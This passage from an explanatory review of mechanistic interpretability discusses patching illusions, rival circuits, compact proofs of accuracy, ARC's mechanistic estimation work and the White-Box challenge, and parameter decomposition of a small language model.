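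The theorem assumes limits on the size of the inputs and the original weights, uses a modified LayerNorm that can be bypassed, and leaves out the final unembedding. It proves that such pairs of networks exist, but not that training would produce them. It also concerns one matrix at a time, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research that works out a whole circuit. Nanda and colleagues, for example, multiplied several matrices and then ablated what they found. An idle matrix would probably not mislead anyone who checked, as they did, what the rest of the network does with its output.

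### Patching a pathway that the model doesn't use

Tests that change activations and measure outputs have a different weakness. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes as predicted, the researcher concludes that the activation carries the relevant information. Many features seem to correspond to directions in activation space rather than single neurons, so researchers also patch one direction and leave the others unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

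Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. Its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. The patches in the table copy information from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patching unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patching the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

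Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is connected but dormant, because it is zero for every input. The sum of units 1 and 2 is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second, so the last patch raises the sum by 4 by adding 2 to each unit. This gives unit 2 a value it never has in normal use, which changes the output to 5. The patch looks as successful as the one on unit 3, although unit 3 still has its old value.

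Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with John giving something to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". They looked for the information about which name came first using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

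| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect its output. Most of the effect of the MLP patch relied on these dimensions, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because every earlier component's output at a given position in the text has to pass through it. They found a similar effect when they changed the facts a larger GPT-2 model recalled, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. This may explain why earlier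 researchers could edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They applied the same check to the small network's unit 3, the unit that Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer. The direction of unit 3 also has a disconnected part, because lowering unit 2 by 1 and raising unit 3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect. So a direction can fail this check and still be the one the network uses.

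Wu and colleagues note that the MLP patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect significant because several components often share a signal, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

The objection is right about the check, but there is other evidence against the MLP direction. Patching the whole layer did nothing useful, and Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They admit that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the hidden layer would make the suspicious direction take the role of unit 3. In GPT-2, their distinction depends on treating heads and MLP layers as separate parts. They also think it unlikely that every MLP layer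 between two communicating heads contains meaningful signals that happen to cancel. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions, including that a patch does not activate a dormant circuit.

### How much freedom should the match have?

The result of an interchange test also depends on how researchers are allowed to match activations to an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the match is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The result holds roughly because a flexible enough match can do the computation itself. If a layer still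 contains the whole input, the match can compute any intermediate value from it, even one the network never uses.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Using small neural networks as the match, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A linear match came close to 100% only when the model had finished training. Allowing only linear matches removes the absurd results, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the model stores information linearly. There is evidence that some concepts are not stored that way.

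Networks with random weights are also a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It recommends running the same analysis on a random network and checking whether the explanation still fits. This identifies explanations that come from the method rather than the network, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit only the trained network.

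### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can check whether different circuits in a language model behave differently, even though they can't list every explanation of the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C", and varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. An automatic search returned different circuits for rare and common tokens, and even for repeated runs on the same kind of token. But the connections found for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

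Many apparent rivals may therefore be incomplete descriptions of one mechanism. The tests could detect a real difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, the circuits for the two rules were not interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable either, so researchers have to check each case.

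A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how strict the test is. A common test keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined groups of neurons in small language models. One question had the answer "Scar" and required first working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the main character changed the models' preferred answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other two-step questions. Across three models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common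 could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The two subsets may carry copies of the same information, so this is stronger evidence against a unique location than against a unique algorithm.

Yavuz also tested a group of 12 chosen neurons on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the group passed the usual controls. But replacing the group's activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

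### What does combining weights and outputs rule out?

The weakness Wen and colleagues describe affects researchers who read weights or attention patterns one part at a time. They could check whether a part matters by ablating it and running the network. The patching problem affects tests based on outputs. In that case, researchers can identify disconnected directions by reading the matrix after an MLP, and dormant ones by recording activations. Wu and colleagues' reply makes clear that a researcher needs several such checks, because a good direction can fail one of them.

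Combining the two kinds of evidence does not remove the ambiguity in Méloux and colleagues' networks, because their tests already used the connections, activations and outputs. The weights determine exactly which numbers the network computes, but not which numbers should count as "true". Similarly, two teams studied the weights and activations of networks that combine rearrangements of objects and still proposed different algorithms.

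*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. If the tests are too weak to separate the candidates, researchers can restrict the explanations they will accept, for example to simple ones. If the network really contains several pathways that are each sufficient, they need more targeted interventions. Either remedy may still leave more than one explanation, as choosing the smallest circuit did in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

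Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Unlike those formulations, two explanations of a network that agree on every input tested so far may make different predictions about the next one. Whether an explanation needs to be unique also depends on what it is for. Someone who only wants to change one answer can use any set of neurons that does so, but someone who wants to be sure that a behaviour is gone needs to know about every pathway that can produce it.

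## Can reading the weights predict behaviour better than testing it?

Some researchers test an explanation of a network by using it to calculate a number from the weights, such as the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They then check how much compute this calculation takes and how accurate it is, compared with running the network on many examples.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

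In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy across all 16.8 million possible inputs.

In these networks, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, which is just enough for the hardest inputs. For 40, 40, 40, 41, the three 40s together get 47% of the attention and the 41 gets 53%. If the factor were below 3, the 40s together would get more attention than the 41.

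Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs. Each proof includes a program that calculates a number from the weights of any network of this design, and a mathematical argument that this number can never be higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a trained network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

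The longest proof runs the network on every input, without using the explanation. A much shorter one relies on attention taking a weighted average, which makes extreme cases the hardest. It therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence, and one other. If the network gets every simplified version of a sequence right, it also gets the original right. There are at most 262,144 such combinations, and the proof assumes the worst order for each.

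Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions. For example, one step replaces the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which a number's score depends only on its size. This is a good approximation because that pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
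| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The explanation reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by a further factor of 16 weakened the guarantee by another 25 points. The last two rows differ in how they add up worst cases. Some quantities hardly depend on one of the numbers, so the better proof replaces each of them with its average and applies the worst case only to the small remainder.

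These proofs are also a strict kind of ablation, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, because they must assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the most harmful values possible. An explanation that leaves out something important therefore gives a poor guarantee. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be better when a network's attention scores were closer to the single pattern, so the guarantee partly measures how faithful the explanation is.

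Testing predicts accuracy much more closely than the proofs do. A thousand random inputs would usually give an estimate within about 0.1 percentage points of the true accuracy, while the proved minimum is 95.3%. But the estimate can be wrong if the sample is unlucky, a risk the proved minimum doesn't carry.

### How small errors add up

The short proofs lose accuracy because they have to allow for every way unexplained errors might combine. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 100.

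Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the table of attention scores, which is a product of several weight matrices. Simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

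This is discouraging for work on larger models, which multiply many more matrices. The transformers in this study also had no MLPs or normalisation, and Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to check the part of the head that copies numbers.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the MLP layer in transformers that add modulo 59 with constant attention. They wanted to predict the layer's output from its weights rather than by fitting formulas to its outputs on every input.

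They found that each neuron's output wave had almost exactly twice the phase of its input wave, and that the phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up such neurons is a way of estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and with more neurons the total gets closer to the exact area:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

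Here $\phi$ is a neuron's input phase, and $k$ is the frequency, written as an angle per step. The right-hand side peaks when $c$ is the correct answer. At the peak, the exact area is 0.667. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases give 0.785 when one of them lines up with the input, and sixteen give 0.693. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely had 512 neurons divided among four frequencies.

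This description explains how a layer that only adds its inputs and applies ReLU can double a wave's frequency. It also lets us bound the approximation error without running the network on all the pairs. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the gaps between neighbouring phases limit how far the rectangles can be from the exact area. This limit is the same for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the time to calculate it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

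The guarantee is loose. Across the four frequencies, the actual error was between 3% and 5% of the typical size of the integral, while the proved limit was between 48% and 70%. Any limit below 100% still shows that the explanation captures something about the layer. Much of the gap between the error and the limit arises because rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for this.

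They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. The integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the 358 key frequencies in those 100 networks.

The work also showed why a network that uses the Pizza algorithm's method can produce logits that look more like the Clock's. The main network averaged its inputs as the Pizza does, yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. The Pizza gives small logits when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, and the second wave makes up for this by raising the logit of the right answer.

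### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it argues that the main difficulty is proving that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate if we treat the digits as random. It would be reasonable to keep that estimate until someone finds a pattern.

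ARC proposes to treat neural networks in the same way. An estimate accounts for all the structure that someone has pointed out and assumes the rest is random. The 10,000 leftover terms above would then contribute about 1 instead of 100. Gabriel Wu, a researcher at ARC, made such an estimate for the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, and the estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved minimums were. But an estimate can be wrong if the network contains structure that nobody has noticed.

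ARC now calls these mechanistic estimates. It has not formally defined "mechanistic", but uses the word for estimates deduced from how the network works rather than generalised from examples. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network for which a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0. Suppose we run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. An estimate based on sampling would be 1, on the assumption that the other inputs are similar. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for all the others until there was a reason to expect otherwise.

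When an event is rare, knowing a network's structure can be far more informative than sampling its outputs. Suppose a network fails only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of failure is then $10^{-18}$. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, while someone who only watches for failures would need about $10^{18}$.

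### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is a demanding baseline because it works on any network, without any understanding of how the network works. If a network is right 95% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs will typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

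The matching sampling principle concerns a network $M_\theta(c,x)$ with weights $\theta$, whose input has two parts, $c$ and $x$. The aim is to estimate the average output over $x$ for a given $c$. ARC conjectures that every network design has an estimation procedure with the following property. For any weights, there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, that allows the procedure to do two things for every number of samples $N$:

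- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network $N$ times.
- Its average squared error is no larger than the error from $N$ random samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\text{estimate}-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

The procedure must also be mechanistic. If it could just take samples, the conjecture would be trivial. The variable $c$ is needed because, if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could contain the answer. The explanation is too short to list the answers for every possible $c$, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

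The explanation is for an algorithm to use, and a person may not be able to understand it. ARC expects that it could be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. In most of the work on modular addition, researchers instead wanted a method they could follow.

The principle is that a good explanation exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. ARC therefore also proposes a version in which a second algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training does. ARC has not proved either version in general.

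ARC also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by at least a small margin. The squared error of sampling shrinks like $1/N$, so its total over all $N$ grows without limit, like the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$. ARC's stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimate always has a finite total. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that this is true for several problems but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The result, published on 4 December 2026, leaves open whether mechanistic estimates can always match sampling.

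### Surprise accounting

Squared error measures how accurate an estimate is, but not whether anything is left to explain. ARC checks this with surprise accounting, which adds two quantities measured in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, which comes from anything in it that just happened to work out. The second is the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given the explanation. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss counts as 1 bit.

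ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this result would have a surprise of 256 bits. The table shows how the total surprise falls as we notice more patterns. Each row includes the patterns from the rows above it.

| Pattern noticed | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
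|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last gate matters because an OR of two random values is TRUE three-quarters of the time. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps on its own, since describing it takes 15 bits, which cancels nearly all the gain. The last pattern shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, so one of the two must be TRUE.

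ARC decides when to stop looking by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. In this example, someone chose one half of the circuit at random and then built the other half to be its opposite, so there should be nothing left to find. For a trained network, ARC compares the total with how strongly training selected the weights, which is harder to measure. By this standard, a lookup table can fully explain memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

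### Three small trained networks

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a test for anyone trying to understand networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest of these reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten weights. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version with perfect accuracy, in which every weight is 1 or −1. It updates its hidden state $h$ after each number $x$ and then computes the logits:

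$$h_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}h+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}x\right),\qquad\text{logits}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}h$$

Suppose the numbers are 3 and 1. The hidden state starts at (0, 0), and reading the 3 gives ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). When the network reads the 1, the old state contributes (−3, 3) and the new number contributes (1, −1). The sum is (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2). The logits are then 0 − 2 = −2 and −0 + 2 = 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

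The same steps work for any two numbers. After the first number $x_0$, one neuron holds $|x_0|$ if $x_0$ is positive and the other holds it if $x_0$ is negative, so the old state always contributes $(-x_0, x_0)$. Adding the second number gives $(x_1-x_0,\ x_0-x_1)$. These two differences are the final logits, so the higher logit always belongs to the smaller number.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. The difference between its logits has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with different positive values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in six regions of the input space. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. In the other two, the answer is right only if the coefficients are nearly equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,000. ARC used this match to calculate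 an error rate very close to the measured one. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate it as accurately. ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits, 22 of which come from the near-equality, and considers the network fully understood.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Understood |
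| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Not understood |

Checking every region separately works for the smallest network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and estimated the accuracy roughly as efficiently as sampling does.

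In the 432-parameter network, it identifies the approximate role of five of the 16 neurons. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Others compute the largest number with one position left out. These values help with the task because they show where the largest number is and how large the second-largest is. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 gives 7, while leaving out either of the other numbers gives 9.

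ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. The hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one, which has fewer neurons. Most of the trained network's neurons have many connections and no known counterpart in the hand-built version. ARC also had no way of handling the errors in its approximations. It has challenged other researchers to estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and says that success would be a major breakthrough.

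Several people who took up the challenge have posted partial analyses online. One found that the network becomes perfectly accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron severely harms its performance. Another fitted the activations of four neurons with a simple formula based on the two largest numbers seen so far. These findings describe the network's behaviour but don't include an estimate of its accuracy derived from the weights, and nobody seems to have published one since.

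### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any input.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its two inputs are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the neuron's average output after ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. This calculation is exact, whereas an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.006.

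Later layers are harder because the outputs of ReLU are no longer normally distributed. The method, called cumulant propagation, summarizes the activations at each layer and uses that summary to calculate the next one. The summary starts with each neuron's average activation and the covariance of each pair of neurons. Higher-order cumulants, which describe relationships among three or more values, measure how far the distribution is from normal. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

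Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, which they tested experimentally. In ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC acknowledges in its summary of the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that the code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

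The new method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in $N$, because $N$ samples will probably not include any. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with less than 30% error. ARC cares most about rare events because a dangerous failure might never appear in testing.

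### Does the advantage last in deeper networks?

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1 to 64 in their main experiment. To find improvements, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited people to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that it strongly expected the best possible methods not to use sampling.

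The first phase used 32 layers of 256 neurons, a depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 8. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), gives some of the reasons. Small errors in the estimated averages built up from layer to layer. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. A method that tracked only averages and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling.

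Contestants who sampled still found the weights useful. The published entry with the lowest squared error used a calculation that takes little compute to find neurons that are almost always off, whose output is zero, and neurons that are almost always on, whose input ReLU leaves unchanged. It then concentrated its samples on the rest. But the survey covers only contestants who described their methods, and the leaders, whose errors were far smaller, did not publish theirs.

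For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This brought the ratio of depth to width back to 1 to 64. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the organisers do not seem to have published final results by early December.

### Random networks are not trained networks

Even a complete solution for random networks would not show that we can predict what a trained network does. Training creates relationships among the weights that random weights almost never have. In a two-layer network that does modular addition, for example, the two input phases of each neuron add up to its output phase. An estimate that treated those phases as unrelated would predict accuracy close to chance, although the network is almost always right.

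Cumulant propagation would have this kind of problem because it assumes that the simplest relationships among neurons matter most. ARC expects that in trained networks, particular relationships among many neurons can matter much more. It plans to give the estimation procedure advice about which relationships to track, and to update this advice after each training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and a single training step as the inductive step. It doesn't yet have a method for the inductive step. The closest result so far, reported in 2025, is partial progress on two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained.

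*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the eventual goal as estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from a model's weights and then training the model to reduce that probability. This would also require a mathematical description of the inputs the model will receive. The random networks had normally distributed inputs, which are easy to describe. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as other cases where such a description is possible. Describing everything that people might type into a language model is much harder.

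## Can the weights of language models be made readable?

ARC's estimates don't require weights that a person can read. But researchers who want to follow a language model's computation themselves need better units than single weights. Turner, Wu and Batson found that even transcoder features didn't give a short description of a one-layer model. Researchers have since tried either taking apart the weights of an ordinary model after training or changing the training so that the weights are easier to read.

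### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only part of what it has learned on any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers. But if we could isolate their contribution, removing it should not change the network's output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant.

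A single matrix shows what such a separation looks like:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the first component gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so we can remove the second. For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, −2). If the network receives only these inputs, it needs just one component at a time. But if it receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs both components every time, and splitting the matrix into its two columns works better. The weights are the same in both cases, so the best decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights.

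Braun and colleagues' attribution-based method, published in January 2025, trains a set of components to meet three objectives:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on each input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few layers and, within each layer, few independent directions.

For minimality, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It keeps only the highest-scoring components, runs the network with their sum, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. In some experiments it also matches some of the hidden activations, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right output by a different computation. The method recovered, with a small error, the known mechanisms of three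 toy networks, one of which computes more functions than it has neurons.

The method was impractical for larger networks because each component took as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on how many components the researchers chose to keep, and they wouldn't know the right number in advance for a real model. In addition, gradients often give a poor estimate of what happens when a component is removed.

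In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in two ways. They first replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction from a layer's input and writes one direction to its output. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but a subcomponent of it needs only 3,840 numbers. They also replaced the gradient estimates with small networks that predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$ on the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply the subcomponent by

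$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises high importance and also penalises changes in the output. A subcomponent should therefore get a low score only if the network works whatever its strength. This method succeeded on two toy networks that had been very difficult to decompose with the earlier one, but the researchers hadn't yet tried it on a language model.

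### Decomposing a small language model

In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published such an attempt, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed everything except the embedding and unembedding, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters.

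Bushnaq and colleagues' main change was to choose some of the ablations adversarially. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, but removing both has no effect, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would miss them. They therefore want the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents they weaken or remove. They can't try every combination, so they use random ones and search for the most damaging ones by gradient ascent. They also penalise subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because some seemed to have two unrelated functions.

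The researchers allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 matrices. The trained decomposition used 9,972 of these, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. In a separate test, raising the limit eightfold hardly changed the number used, whereas transcoders used most of the extra features they were given. This is some evidence that the number of subcomponents reflects the model and not just the researchers' settings.

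The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the original model. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the subcomponents.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths for unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
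| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

All the subcomponents together closely match the original model. But an explanation of a particular input uses only the important ones, and with these alone the model is no better than the original was after about a tenth of its training. The labels "important" and "unimportant" also fail under a strong enough attack. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much the output probabilities differ, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the predictions had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the model clearly can't do without the "unimportant" subcomponents under every possible ablation.

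### How one attention mechanism works

The decomposition is most useful in attention layers, where several heads can perform one function together. An attention score measures the match between a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues split the query and key matrices into subcomponents, which let them write each score as a sum of contributions from pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

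They used these pairs to explain how the layer attends to the previous token. One head does this most strongly and is usually called the previous-token head, but other heads in the layer do it too. The researchers multiplied the weights of one pair of subcomponents that stood out, allowing for the distance between tokens. They found that the pair strongly raises attention to the most recent tokens and has a weak or negative effect further back. The same pattern appeared in several heads.

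This calculation uses data only to determine whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative. The researchers then tested their reading on text. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any of the other query subcomponents had little effect. Removing the pair's contribution to the scores had the same result in every head that had been attending to recent tokens. The agreement between the weights and the ablations is strong evidence for a single mechanism that spans several heads and that a study of one head at a time would have split up.

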